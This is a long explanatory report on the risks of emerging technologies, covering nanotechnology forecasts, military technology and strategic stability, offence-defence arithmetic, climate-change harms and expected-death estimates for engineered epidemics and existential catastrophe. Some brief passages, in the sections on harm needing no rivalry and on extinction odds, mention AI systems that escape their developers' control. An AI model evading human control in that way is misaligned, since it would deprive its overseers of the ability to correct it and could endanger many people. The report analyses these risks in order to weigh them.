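AI has begun to help with the slow manual work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has an AI system that can position individual molecules. The system spent more than 25 hours building one structure, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026).

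The larger effect may come through biology. In 1981 Drexler proposed using proteins, which already build things inside cells, to make progressively tougher machines. For decades nobody could design proteins well enough. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and newer design tools have removed this obstacle. He adds that the chain of steps ahead "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices.

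Drexler, who first warned about nanotechnology, also now thinks molecular manufacturing matters less than it once seemed to and is secondary to AI. He expects AI to expand what people can make and do in many other ways, with broadly similar consequences.

### Two decades of deadlines

The forecasts were nearly all too early. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that it would come within three decades, a period that ends in 2033, and reports that he thought it might take only ten years. In ScienceBlog's *Perilous Problems That Lie Ahead*, his organisation asked whether molecular manufacturing might "burst onto the scene before 2020", or even 2015. Such a question can alarm readers as much as a prediction, though it can't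 be proved wrong. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s, a decade that has three years left.

When Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists before its 2015 review, Drexler and Phoenix still thought a dangerous form of nanotechnology might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone correctly thought it was further off. Drexler and Phoenix were not clearly wrong, however, because their condition was never met. Closeness to laboratory work seems to have helped the other three make better forecasts, but in the 2025 biology trial the virologists made the worst ones.

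Ten-year forecasts are still common. Sun (2026), in *中国原子级制造*, reports that Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, thinks atomic-scale manufacturing may reach industry within the next decade. Song is referring to advanced chips and materials, a much more modest goal than a nanofactory.

### Altmann's list

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann separately warned of nearer dangers. Altmann (2004), in *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, noted that more than a quarter of the US government's nanotechnology programme was military, while studies of the technology's effects largely ignored military uses. Altmann (2006), in *Military Nanotechnology*, described what might arrive in ten to twenty years, including tiny robots and missiles, implants in soldiers' bodies and autonomous fighting systems.

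Altmann proposed preventive arms control: agreeing limits on a weapon before armies have it, as governments had done in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people. He asked whether each use would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make military confrontation less stable, or endanger people in peacetime. Eight uses worried him most: small sensors, small missiles, small satellites, small robots, firearms without metal, implants and other changes to the body, autonomous weapons, and new biochemical weapons. He wanted specific bans or limits on these that would spare useful civilian products. For implants that would improve memory or control moods, he favoured a moratorium until civilian society had decided what was acceptable, according to a review in Forum on Physics & Society.

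About ten years after the book appeared, Altmann checked his timetable. About a third of his dates had proved roughly right, and he postponed the others by five to ten years.

Altmann's list has proved more accurate than the predictions about nanofactories. Small drones, some of them partly autonomous, dominate the war in Ukraine, and armies depend on swarms of small satellites. Hobbyists have been printing guns almost entirely from plastic since 2013. But no army is known to fight with brain implants or insect-sized missiles. The developments he foresaw rely mostly on cheap cameras, batteries, phone parts and software. Few people would call these nanotechnology, although the chips inside them have parts small enough to qualify. This hardly matters for arms control, because Altmann wanted to limit particular weapons regardless of how they were made.

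He was largely right, but his warnings had little effect. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and armies have kept developing them.

### Other warnings with dates

In December 2008 a US congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent concluded that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. No such attack took place in that period. Western intelligence agencies attributed the worst chemical attack of those years, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, to the Syrian government. In 2015 the Islamic State group fired shells at a Syrian town containing mustard gas, which armies had used in the First World War. Read literally, the warning came true two years late, but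 on a tiny scale.

Rees bet money on a similar prediction, that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. Covid-19 had killed a million people by the autumn of 2020, but its origin is unsettled, so it is not clear who was right.

The World Economic Forum's *8 emerging technologies transforming international security*, from 2015, is harder to judge because it mostly describes what technologies "could" do. It lists drones, autonomous weapons, wearable devices, 3D printing, renewable energy, nanotechnology, biological weapons and biochemical weapons. Drones were an excellent choice, and autonomous weapons a reasonable one. Wearable devices caused an accidental security scare in 2018, when analysts noticed that a map published by the fitness app Strava showed soldiers' jogging routes around military bases. There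 is little sign that renewable energy or nanotechnology has upset relations between states.

The omissions are more serious. The list had no separate entry for cyberattacks, two years before NotPetya, and it included AI only as a component of autonomous weapons.

Experts have tended to underestimate progress in AI itself. In the 2012 survey that the Future of Humanity Institute cited, researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. It is too early to check these forecasts, as the two decades end in 2032, but researchers have since come to expect faster progress. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they put that date at 2047.

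Shorter-term forecasts have already failed. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected a score of about 13 per cent, but the best model scored 50 per cent. The biosecurity experts who thought AI would not match leading virologists until after 2030 also underestimated how fast it would improve.

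A handful of well-known cases, which people remember because the errors were striking, cannot establish that people overestimate progress with physical things and underestimate progress with software, which is easier to copy and improve. People have also underestimated progress with physical things. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

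### Averted, late or wrong?

Someone who says their warning did not come true because people listened should be able to name the action that prevented the harm. The 2008 commission could not easily do so, because in January 2010 it gave the US government a failing grade for its preparations against biological attack.

Nobody prevented molecular manufacturing by treaty either. Drexler believes false ideas about its feasibility slowed the field, while Jones thinks the science was simply very hard. If Drexler is right, Smalley's attack on the idea, made partly to protect nanotechnology funding, postponed the danger more than any proposal to control it did.

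A warning may also be early rather than wrong. The more confident it was, the more an uneventful period counts against it. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy, and one puts the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 50 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. If nothing happens, the chance that the first forecaster had the better estimate falls from 50 to 34 per cent, and after a second quiet decade to 22 per cent. If they had said 10 per cent and 1 per cent, the first quiet decade would lower it only to 48 per cent. The commission's forecast was confident, so five years without an attack are real evidence against its judgement.

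An early warning can lead governments to spend heavily on the wrong danger, but monitoring a technology costs little. In 2015, the specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought that anyone following the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised by molecular manufacturing, unless a government developed it in secret. People did all the design work then. If AI takes over more of it, the time between the first clear signs and a usable machine could shrink. Those signs would include long sequences of steps completed without errors, work at room temperature, and devices that can make their own parts.

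## Does new technology cause instability, or does politics?

Russia invaded Ukraine because President Putin wanted control of the country, not because of drones. Small drones, the most successful prediction on Altmann's list, dominate the fighting, but both armies adopted them in large numbers only once the war had begun. Many scholars think this is the usual order of events. They argue that technology rarely changes the risk of war by itself, because leaders' aims, military doctrine and old rivalries determine how armies use it. If they are right, a government that wants to avoid war should worry more about its disputes than about new technology.

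### Threats that came before the weapons

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used three Cold War cases to test whether new technology had caused escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. One case was MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. *The People Behind the Guns*, a commentary on the study published by South Asian Voices, explains that the technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary. As it improved, Western leaders became more cautious about escalation. If the technology had determined policy, the threats should have grown as it improved.

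Talmadge concluded that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but seldom causes it alone. More often it speeds up escalation that leaders already have political or military reasons to consider. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, found a similar emphasis on human choices in other articles from the same journal issue. One of them, on computer networks, argued that a country that runs its forces through a few central systems gives an enemy a reason to attack those systems early, and has a reason to strike first itself before it loses them. More dispersed networks reduce this risk.

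Grauer also pointed out weaknesses in the collection. The contributors defined strategic stability in different ways, and they mostly studied one technology at a time, although armies will use several together. Talmadge's three cases all come from the Cold War, which ended without nuclear war, so they offer little evidence of how a rare disaster might begin. In an earlier study of China, Talmadge had given technology a larger role. A conventional war with the United States might endanger China's nuclear forces, and Chinese leaders who feared the worst might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

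South Asian Voices applies the argument to India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. But the plan was old, and Pakistan had wanted international attention for Kashmir long before it had the bomb. This evidence isn't decisive, since Pakistani generals may have finally used the plan because they thought nuclear weapons would limit India's response. South Asian Voices itself expects technology to matter more in South Asia than it did in the Cold War. India and Pakistan are neighbours and clash often, so even a small improvement in one side's technology could make the other fear a first strike.

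### Who has the weapons

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War*, argues that politics matters more than technology because states usually use technology for aims they already had. The United States and its allies benefit from the existing international order, so they would use new weapons to defend it. Russia and China want to change that order and might use a military advantage against a vulnerable American ally, which could lead to nuclear war. Kroenig cites a count in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents.

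Kroenig also rejects the "use them or lose them" argument as a false choice. A government that fears losing its missiles can do many things besides wait for an attack or launch one. It could, for example, move them, put them on alert or negotiate, all of which are safer than starting a nuclear war.

Even if Kroenig is right about American intentions, Russian and Chinese leaders will act on what they believe those intentions to be. They may be exaggerating their complaints about Golden Dome, but a security dilemma requires only that some of their fear is real.

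Armed forces also differ in how well they use what they have. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but the Germans massed theirs for a breakthrough and defeated France in six weeks. Horowitz (2020), in *Do Emerging Military Technologies Matter for International Politics*, reviewed research on cyber weapons, drones and AI. Scholars disagreed about their consequences but tended to agree that much depends on whether military organisations can use them effectively. Horowitz also noted how little evidence there was about the newest technologies, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that they are dangerous or that they are safe.

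### When attacking is easy

Scholars who give technology a larger role usually rely on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, because attackers expect to win with few losses and are more tempted to strike first. He thought conquest had rarely been easy in modern times, but that leaders had often believed it was. His version of the balance included geography, social conditions and alliances as well as technology.

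Critics have challenged the theory. Keir Lieber studied railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and argued in 2000 that beliefs about whether technology favoured attack had little effect on leaders' decisions about war. He later argued that German leaders in 1914 expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. If so, the theory loses its best-known example, though historians still disagree about what those leaders expected. James Fearon suggested in 1997 that easy conquest might even discourage war, because when either side could conquer the other, a cautious leader may not want to risk total defeat.

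*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a mathematical model to compare how well two states fare as attack becomes easier relative to defence. They do best when defence is much easier, since they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller. That would be little comfort with a contagious biological weapon, because the pandemic could continue long after the attack ended.

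Some writers doubt that the offense-defense balance changes much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, drew on a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that such deaths do not measure the balance. Hydrogen bombs, for example, made attacking cities far easier than defending them, but nobody has used one in a war.

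### A hundred software flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the advantage between attacker and defender can change as both sides invest more, even if the technology stays the same. Favouring the attacker is therefore not a fixed property of a technology such as AI, although people often talk as if it were.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker can use an average of *A* × (100 − *D*)/100 flaws.

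| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that few remain to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasions. A small defending army has to leave part of its front thinly held, and the attacker can mass its troops there, but a large enough army can hold the whole front. They think France might have defended itself better against Germany's invasion if both sides had been given twice the resources, because cost was one reason France did not extend its fortifications along the Belgian border.

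AI tools could move software security towards the bottom of the table, but defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. In DARPA's 2025 competition, automated systems found 86 per cent of planted flaws but repaired only 68 per cent. At those rates, an attacker with equally good tools could use about 28 of every 100 flaws if the two sides' tools searched independently, or 18 if they found exactly the same flaws. An attacker may need only one, and even if the defender had repaired 90, an attacker who independently found ten would on average have one that still worked.

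Missile defence probably never reaches the stage at which more investment by both sides helps the defender. Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping its target and the defender fires two at every missile. About two of every ten missiles will get through, so an attack with 100 missiles does more damage than an attack with ten, even with the same ratio of interceptors to missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, since many defending drones could hover around a target and block every approach, but they are unsure. They leave attacks with pathogens to future research and take no position on whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely.

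### A bear at the fence

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it wrongly set off the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before any nuclear-armed fighters took off. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, retell the story as a warning about automated alerts. Outside a crisis, the faulty alarm would probably have been only a minor embarrassment, but the crisis would also have been less dangerous without nuclear-armed aircraft on alert.

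Technology and politics can both matter because their effects multiply. Suppose two nuclear powers have a serious crisis once every 20 years, and one crisis in 100 ends in nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war is then 0.05 per cent. A new weapon that doubled the danger within each crisis would raise the risk to 0.1 per cent, even if crises were no more frequent. Diplomacy that halved the number of crises would bring it back to 0.05 per cent. Talmadge's findings are consistent with this account. On this view, new weapons are threat multipliers, like climate change.

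Trinkunas and Lin call the contributors to the later roundtable they introduce "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term, a gloomier judgement than Talmadge's. The contributors worry that an attacker might use conventional or cyber weapons to disable part of a country's nuclear forces, gambling that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. They also worry that hype about new technology influences what governments build before any crisis begins.

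Trinkunas and Lin admit that new weapons have not led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine so far. They also describe politics affecting technology. Russian nuclear threats made the United States more careful about what it supplied, so Ukraine developed its own long-range drones and missiles. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, Nelson (2025) is more hopeful than the roundtable, arguing that some new technologies could strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, especially if arms control limits what weapons can do and not just how many there are.

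### Thirty experts and twelve technologies

In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) tried to measure expert opinion more systematically. In the autumn of 2021, the three researchers, then at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, asked 30 experts to assess military uses of twelve technologies up to 2040. The survey had 54 questions about each technology. The experts scored the technology's possible good and bad effects from zero to five, and could skip technologies they did not know well.

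The results covered three things: arms races, the temptation to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and humanitarian rules in war. On balance, the experts expected eleven of the twelve technologies to make nuclear arms races more likely and eleven to weaken humanitarian rules. They were evenly divided on crises, expecting six technologies to make them more dangerous and six to make them safer. Six did harm on all three counts:

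- AI in weapons
- AI in cyber operations
- AI in information warfare
- anti-satellite weapons
- hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre
- directed-energy weapons, such as lasers

The experts thought AI for intelligence and command would reduce the danger of arms races and crises by giving leaders a clearer picture of events. They also expected great-power rivalry to be the main reason for developing all these technologies, which supports the view that politics is the underlying cause of instability.

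Surprisingly, synthetic biology was among the six technologies that would make crises safer. This may be because the questions were about nuclear first strikes, warning systems and time to decide. An engineered pandemic could kill millions without affecting any of these, so a low score for danger in this study does not mean a technology is safe. The study also left out geoengineering and molecular manufacturing.

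Favaro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They found the experts through their own professional contacts, and all 30 were based in Western Europe or North America, though many of the questions were about Russia and China. They finished the survey before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Setting 2040 as the end date may have encouraged the experts to say that all twelve technologies would be ready by then. An earlier review of military forecasts, which Favaro and colleagues cite, found them more accurate for physical technologies than for those that gather and process information. Half of the twelve were uses of AI or quantum technology, and most of these gather and process information.

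Favaro had used a similar method in a 2021 study at King's College London, which sorted ten technologies by how they might affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (2021) published a summary, which the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, republished.

| Effect | Technologies | Result in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deepfakes; jamming or deceiving satellites | Leaders get false or missing information |
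| Compress | Hypersonic missiles; AI-powered cyberattacks; anti-satellite weapons; spacecraft that approach other satellites; drone swarms | Leaders have less time to decide |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons | A country may stop an attack, or its enemy's retaliation |
| Illuminate | AI and small satellites for surveillance | Leaders get better information |

The study ranks the "distort" group as the most worrying. Later events give this ranking only limited support. The 2025 fake video of Pakistan's military spokesman apparently changed no government decisions. Trinkunas and Lin also report that hypersonic missiles and other advanced weapons have not performed in Ukraine as people predicted before the war.

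The "illuminate" category may be too optimistic. Satellites that show a president that no attack is coming could also find an enemy's mobile missiles, a capability that Trinkunas and Lin list as a danger. Which effect matters more will depend partly on whether the satellites' owner wants reassurance or targets, so grouping technologies by effect still requires considering politics.

### Slow organisations

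In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They would reform institutions where that helps, rather than treat such delays as permanent.

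They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI systems do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled concerned well-defined tasks, so it is compatible with this result.

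Kapoor and colleagues write about medicine, work and institutions, not war. Applied to armed forces, their argument is consistent with Horowitz's review and casts doubt on the idea that a lead of a few months in AI would let one country dominate the rest. A general with a brilliant plan from an AI system would still need factories, trained soldiers and officers willing to carry it out. But armies can change quickly when they are losing people every day, as Ukraine's has, and a cyberattack needs much less reorganisation than an invasion.

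Slow organisations are also vulnerable, since hackers can adopt a new AI model much faster than a hospital can update its computers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

### Harm that needs no rivalry

The political objection weakens the claim that emerging technologies will damage relations between states. If leaders' aims matter most, a new weapon will be far more dangerous between enemies than between friends. Britain and France could destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, but few Americans worry that they will.

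The objection is weaker for solar geoengineering. Kroenig assumes that states use technology for aims they already have, but no government could want to set the world's temperature until doing so seemed possible. The technology could therefore create a dispute over how much cooling is desirable between two countries with no earlier quarrel, though politics would still decide whether they compromised.

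The argument that politics causes the instability mostly doesn't apply to the other route to harm, in which a technology directly kills large numbers of people, because accidents and lone attackers don't require rivalry between states. A virus that escaped from a laboratory would spread in the same way whether its makers were at peace or at war. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters sent in the United States on Bruce Ivins, who worked for the US government. An AI system that its developers could not control would be dangerous even if only one country had the technology.

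Politics affects how often accidents happen. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a weapons programme. Companies or governments racing to develop a technology may also skip safety tests. Better relations between states would reduce those risks, but would not stop a civilian laboratory from making a mistake.

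## Is the danger as large as that from climate change?

The simplest way to compare the dangers of emerging technologies and climate change is in terms of deaths. Researchers can estimate how many people climate change has already killed, but for emerging technologies they mostly have to multiply the chance of a disaster, such as an escaped virus, by the number of people it might kill, and both numbers are guesses.

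### What warming already costs

Heat kills about half a million people a year. SEforALL, an organisation that promotes clean energy and cooling, compares three estimates made in different ways: 546,000 a year for 2012 to 2021, 539,246 from the Global Burden of Disease study, and 490,000 for 2000 to 2019.

Many of these people would have died of heat without climate change. A 2021 study of 732 places in 43 countries attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths to human-caused warming, which would be roughly 185,000 of half a million. Milder winters also save lives. The study that produced the 490,000 figure estimated that cold killed about nine times as many people as heat. It also found that since 2000 the share of deaths due to cold had fallen by more than the share due to heat had risen, although better heating and housing may explain part of the fall.

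Climate change also kills in other ways. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, not counting deaths from floods, storms or wars. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated that warming of around 4 °C would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100, or about a million a year. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), by 146 experts, calls on governments to recognise climate change as a global health emergency because the harm to health is growing faster than efforts to limit it. A reasonable yardstick for the coming decades is therefore 200,000 to a million deaths a year.

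Economists disagree much more about the economic losses. DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change, estimates that 3 °C of warming would reduce world output by 3.12 per cent. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), that figure has three parts: 1.62 points from published studies, one point for tipping points (abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet) and half a point, chosen by judgement, for anything the studies missed. Another summary, of 69 estimates, gives a loss of about 2.1 per cent.

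The size of the economic damage from climate change depends largely on whether heat slows growth permanently. If 3 °C of warming cut growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, as one estimate implies, the world economy would be about a quarter smaller after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares studies that find permanent effects on growth, which imply losses of more than 15 per cent over the century, with studies that find temporary effects, which imply losses of a few per cent at most.

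*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) gives the highest estimate. Earlier studies compared hot and cool years within each country and typically found that 1 °C of warming cost 1 to 3 per cent of output. Bilal and Känzig used global temperature, which is more closely linked to extreme weather, and found that 1 °C cost more than 20 per cent in the long run. Their method can detect damage that spreads between countries through trade, but it relies on much less data, because there is one global temperature series instead of one for each country.

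A prominent *Nature* study that had predicted a 19 per cent loss of world output by 2050 was retracted in December 2025. Its results had depended heavily on faulty data from one small economy, Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says a new version will be submitted. The corrected figure is 17 per cent, but the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* describes two further criticisms. Regions of the same country are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably wider than the study suggested, and its way of adding up effects over several years may have exaggerated the damage. The institute's own estimates, from different data, are of the same order of magnitude.

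### The hottest futures

The worst outcomes of climate change depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit and on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is the concentration before industrialisation. The concentration today is about 430. If it stopped rising at 500, the eventual warming would be 2.5 °C with a sensitivity of 3 °C and 4.2 °C with a sensitivity of 5 °C. In RCP 8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, the concentration passes 900 by 2100, and the eventual warming would be more than 5 °C with the lower sensitivity and more than 8 °C with the higher one.

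Ord argues in *The Precipice Revisited* that such extreme warming has become less likely because emissions are well below RCP 8.5, partly as a result of government action, and because scientists have learned more about climate sensitivity. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to put the chance that this sensitivity was above 4.5 °C at about one in six. The panel now thinks it is 95 per cent likely to be below 5 °C.

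A 5 per cent chance is still far higher than most probabilities that forecasters give for technological catastrophes. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had paid too little attention to warming above 3 °C, and to the famines, wars and failing governments that might follow. Most economic estimates also leave out tipping points. Nobody has convincingly described how 5 °C of warming could kill everyone, but it could easily cause a global catastrophe.

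### Does a warmer climate cause wars?

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest attempt to establish what experts think about climate and war. Eleven leading scholars, who had often disagreed in print, each gave a six-to-eight-hour interview and then met for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century.

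The scholars also ranked 16 causes of conflict, and judged poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence the most influential. Climate ranked low, and they were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13 per cent if the world warmed by about 2 °C and 26 per cent if it warmed by about 4 °C, assuming that countries were otherwise as developed as they are now. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

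Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, admires the method but objects that the scholars were judging climate in general, including natural droughts and El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Their 5 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the effect of greenhouse gases. Hulme thinks that reducing poverty and strengthening institutions would prevent more wars than cutting emissions would. According to a summary by the research-tracking service Altmetric of a review in *Nature Climate Change*, researchers tend to study accessible places that are already violent, so they may overstate the link between climate and conflict.

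Later work has found a modest effect of extreme climate on conflict. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* pools many more studies than earlier surveys and confirms that extreme climate is associated with more violence between groups, but the average effect is smaller than those surveys found. Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict*, found no general tendency for climate-related migration to cause conflict. Such conflict was one of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' worries in 2007.

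Another study used El Niño as a natural experiment, with data on conflicts from 1950 to 2023. According to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, the risk of conflict rose only once drought passed certain thresholds. Justin Mankin, one of the researchers, said that social and political causes mattered far more. He also warned against treating climate as a security problem, because this "invites militarized responses" to failures of development and government.

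Mach and colleagues deliberately left out wars between countries, which are the main concern in debates about AI, missile defence and geoengineering. The evidence that climate change makes states fight one another is therefore thin too. Nobody has asked a comparable group of scholars what share of the risk of war is due to new technology. The 2021 survey of military technologies used scores, which cannot be converted into percentages.

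### Probability times deaths

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 gave a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000, the expected toll would be 300 deaths a year, a tiny fraction of the deaths from heat. The experts put the chance at 1.5 per cent if AI matched leading virologists, which would raise the expected toll to 1,500 deaths a year.

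But 100,000 deaths was the minimum for an epidemic to count. If a typical one killed ten million people, fewer than Covid-19 killed in its first two years, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year without the effect of AI, or 150,000 with it. The higher figure is close to the estimate of heat deaths due to climate change. The result depends more on the assumed size of the epidemic, which changes it a hundredfold, than on AI's effect on the probability, which changes it fivefold.

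Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a more detailed model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and leaves out anthrax and state weapons programmes. Righetti estimated how many people have scientific training, what share could make a virus, what share would try in a given year, and how often the authorities would stop them. Righetti put the chance that an attack would start an epidemic at about one in five, and the central guess for the number of deaths was 2.5 million.

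Righetti then imagined that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, while nobody added new safeguards. In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000. GovAI values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated half that increase, from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths.

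The 14,000 is the middle of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Expected harm should be an average, which a few very bad possibilities raise well above the middle value. If the results follow a lognormal curve, a common pattern for quantities that vary this much, the average would be nearly 60,000. On the other hand, the scenario may never happen. The 2025 laboratory trial did not find a 10-percentage-point gain among novices, although AI models have improved since then.

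Nobody has made a similar calculation for solar geoengineering, military neuroscience or molecular manufacturing.

### Two hundred billion dollars

In its 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute calculated expected harm in money. It took the world's yearly output, then $70 trillion, and assumed it would never grow. It discounted future output at 3 per cent a year, because people value money less the later they receive it. On these assumptions, all future output is worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion, today.

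They then assumed a 10 per cent chance of technological catastrophe over the century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and supposed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value. Multiplying $2,333 trillion by 0.001 and then by 0.1 gives $233 billion a year, which they rounded down to "at least $200 billion". Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss a year |
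|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 1% instead of 3% | $700 billion |
| Risk of 1% a century instead of 10% | $23 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything, not a tenth | $2,333 billion |

The 10 per cent figure, which came from the 2008 conference survey, matters most because it has the least support.

The original $233 billion was about 0.33 per cent of world output, roughly a tenth of the loss that DICE predicts from 3 °C of warming. If the catastrophe destroyed everything, the expected loss would be 3.3 per cent of output, slightly more than the DICE figure. Which danger looks larger therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be. The calculation also does not show that governments should spend $200 billion a year, which would make sense only if the money removed the entire risk.

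### The odds of extinction

Toby Ord, who signed the 2014 brief, later estimated the risk of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines this as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He put the total chance this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave AI a chance of one in ten and climate change one in a thousand, so by his estimates AI is a hundred times as likely to cause such a catastrophe.

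In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, estimated some of the same risks and tried to persuade one another. Specialists in each field were more worried than the superforecasters.

| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
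|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Not asked | Not asked |

Ord's estimates differ from the tournament's partly because a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. The tournament had no question about extinction from climate change, so its results cannot confirm or refute his ranking of AI above climate.

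Ord said that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic critique, argues that even this range is too precise. It is also unclear whether his figure for AI covers only systems that escape human control, or also people's misuse of systems that remain under control. Ord put the combined risk from nanotechnology, permanent dictatorship, alien life and a few other hazards at one in fifty, but gave no separate figure for nanotechnology.

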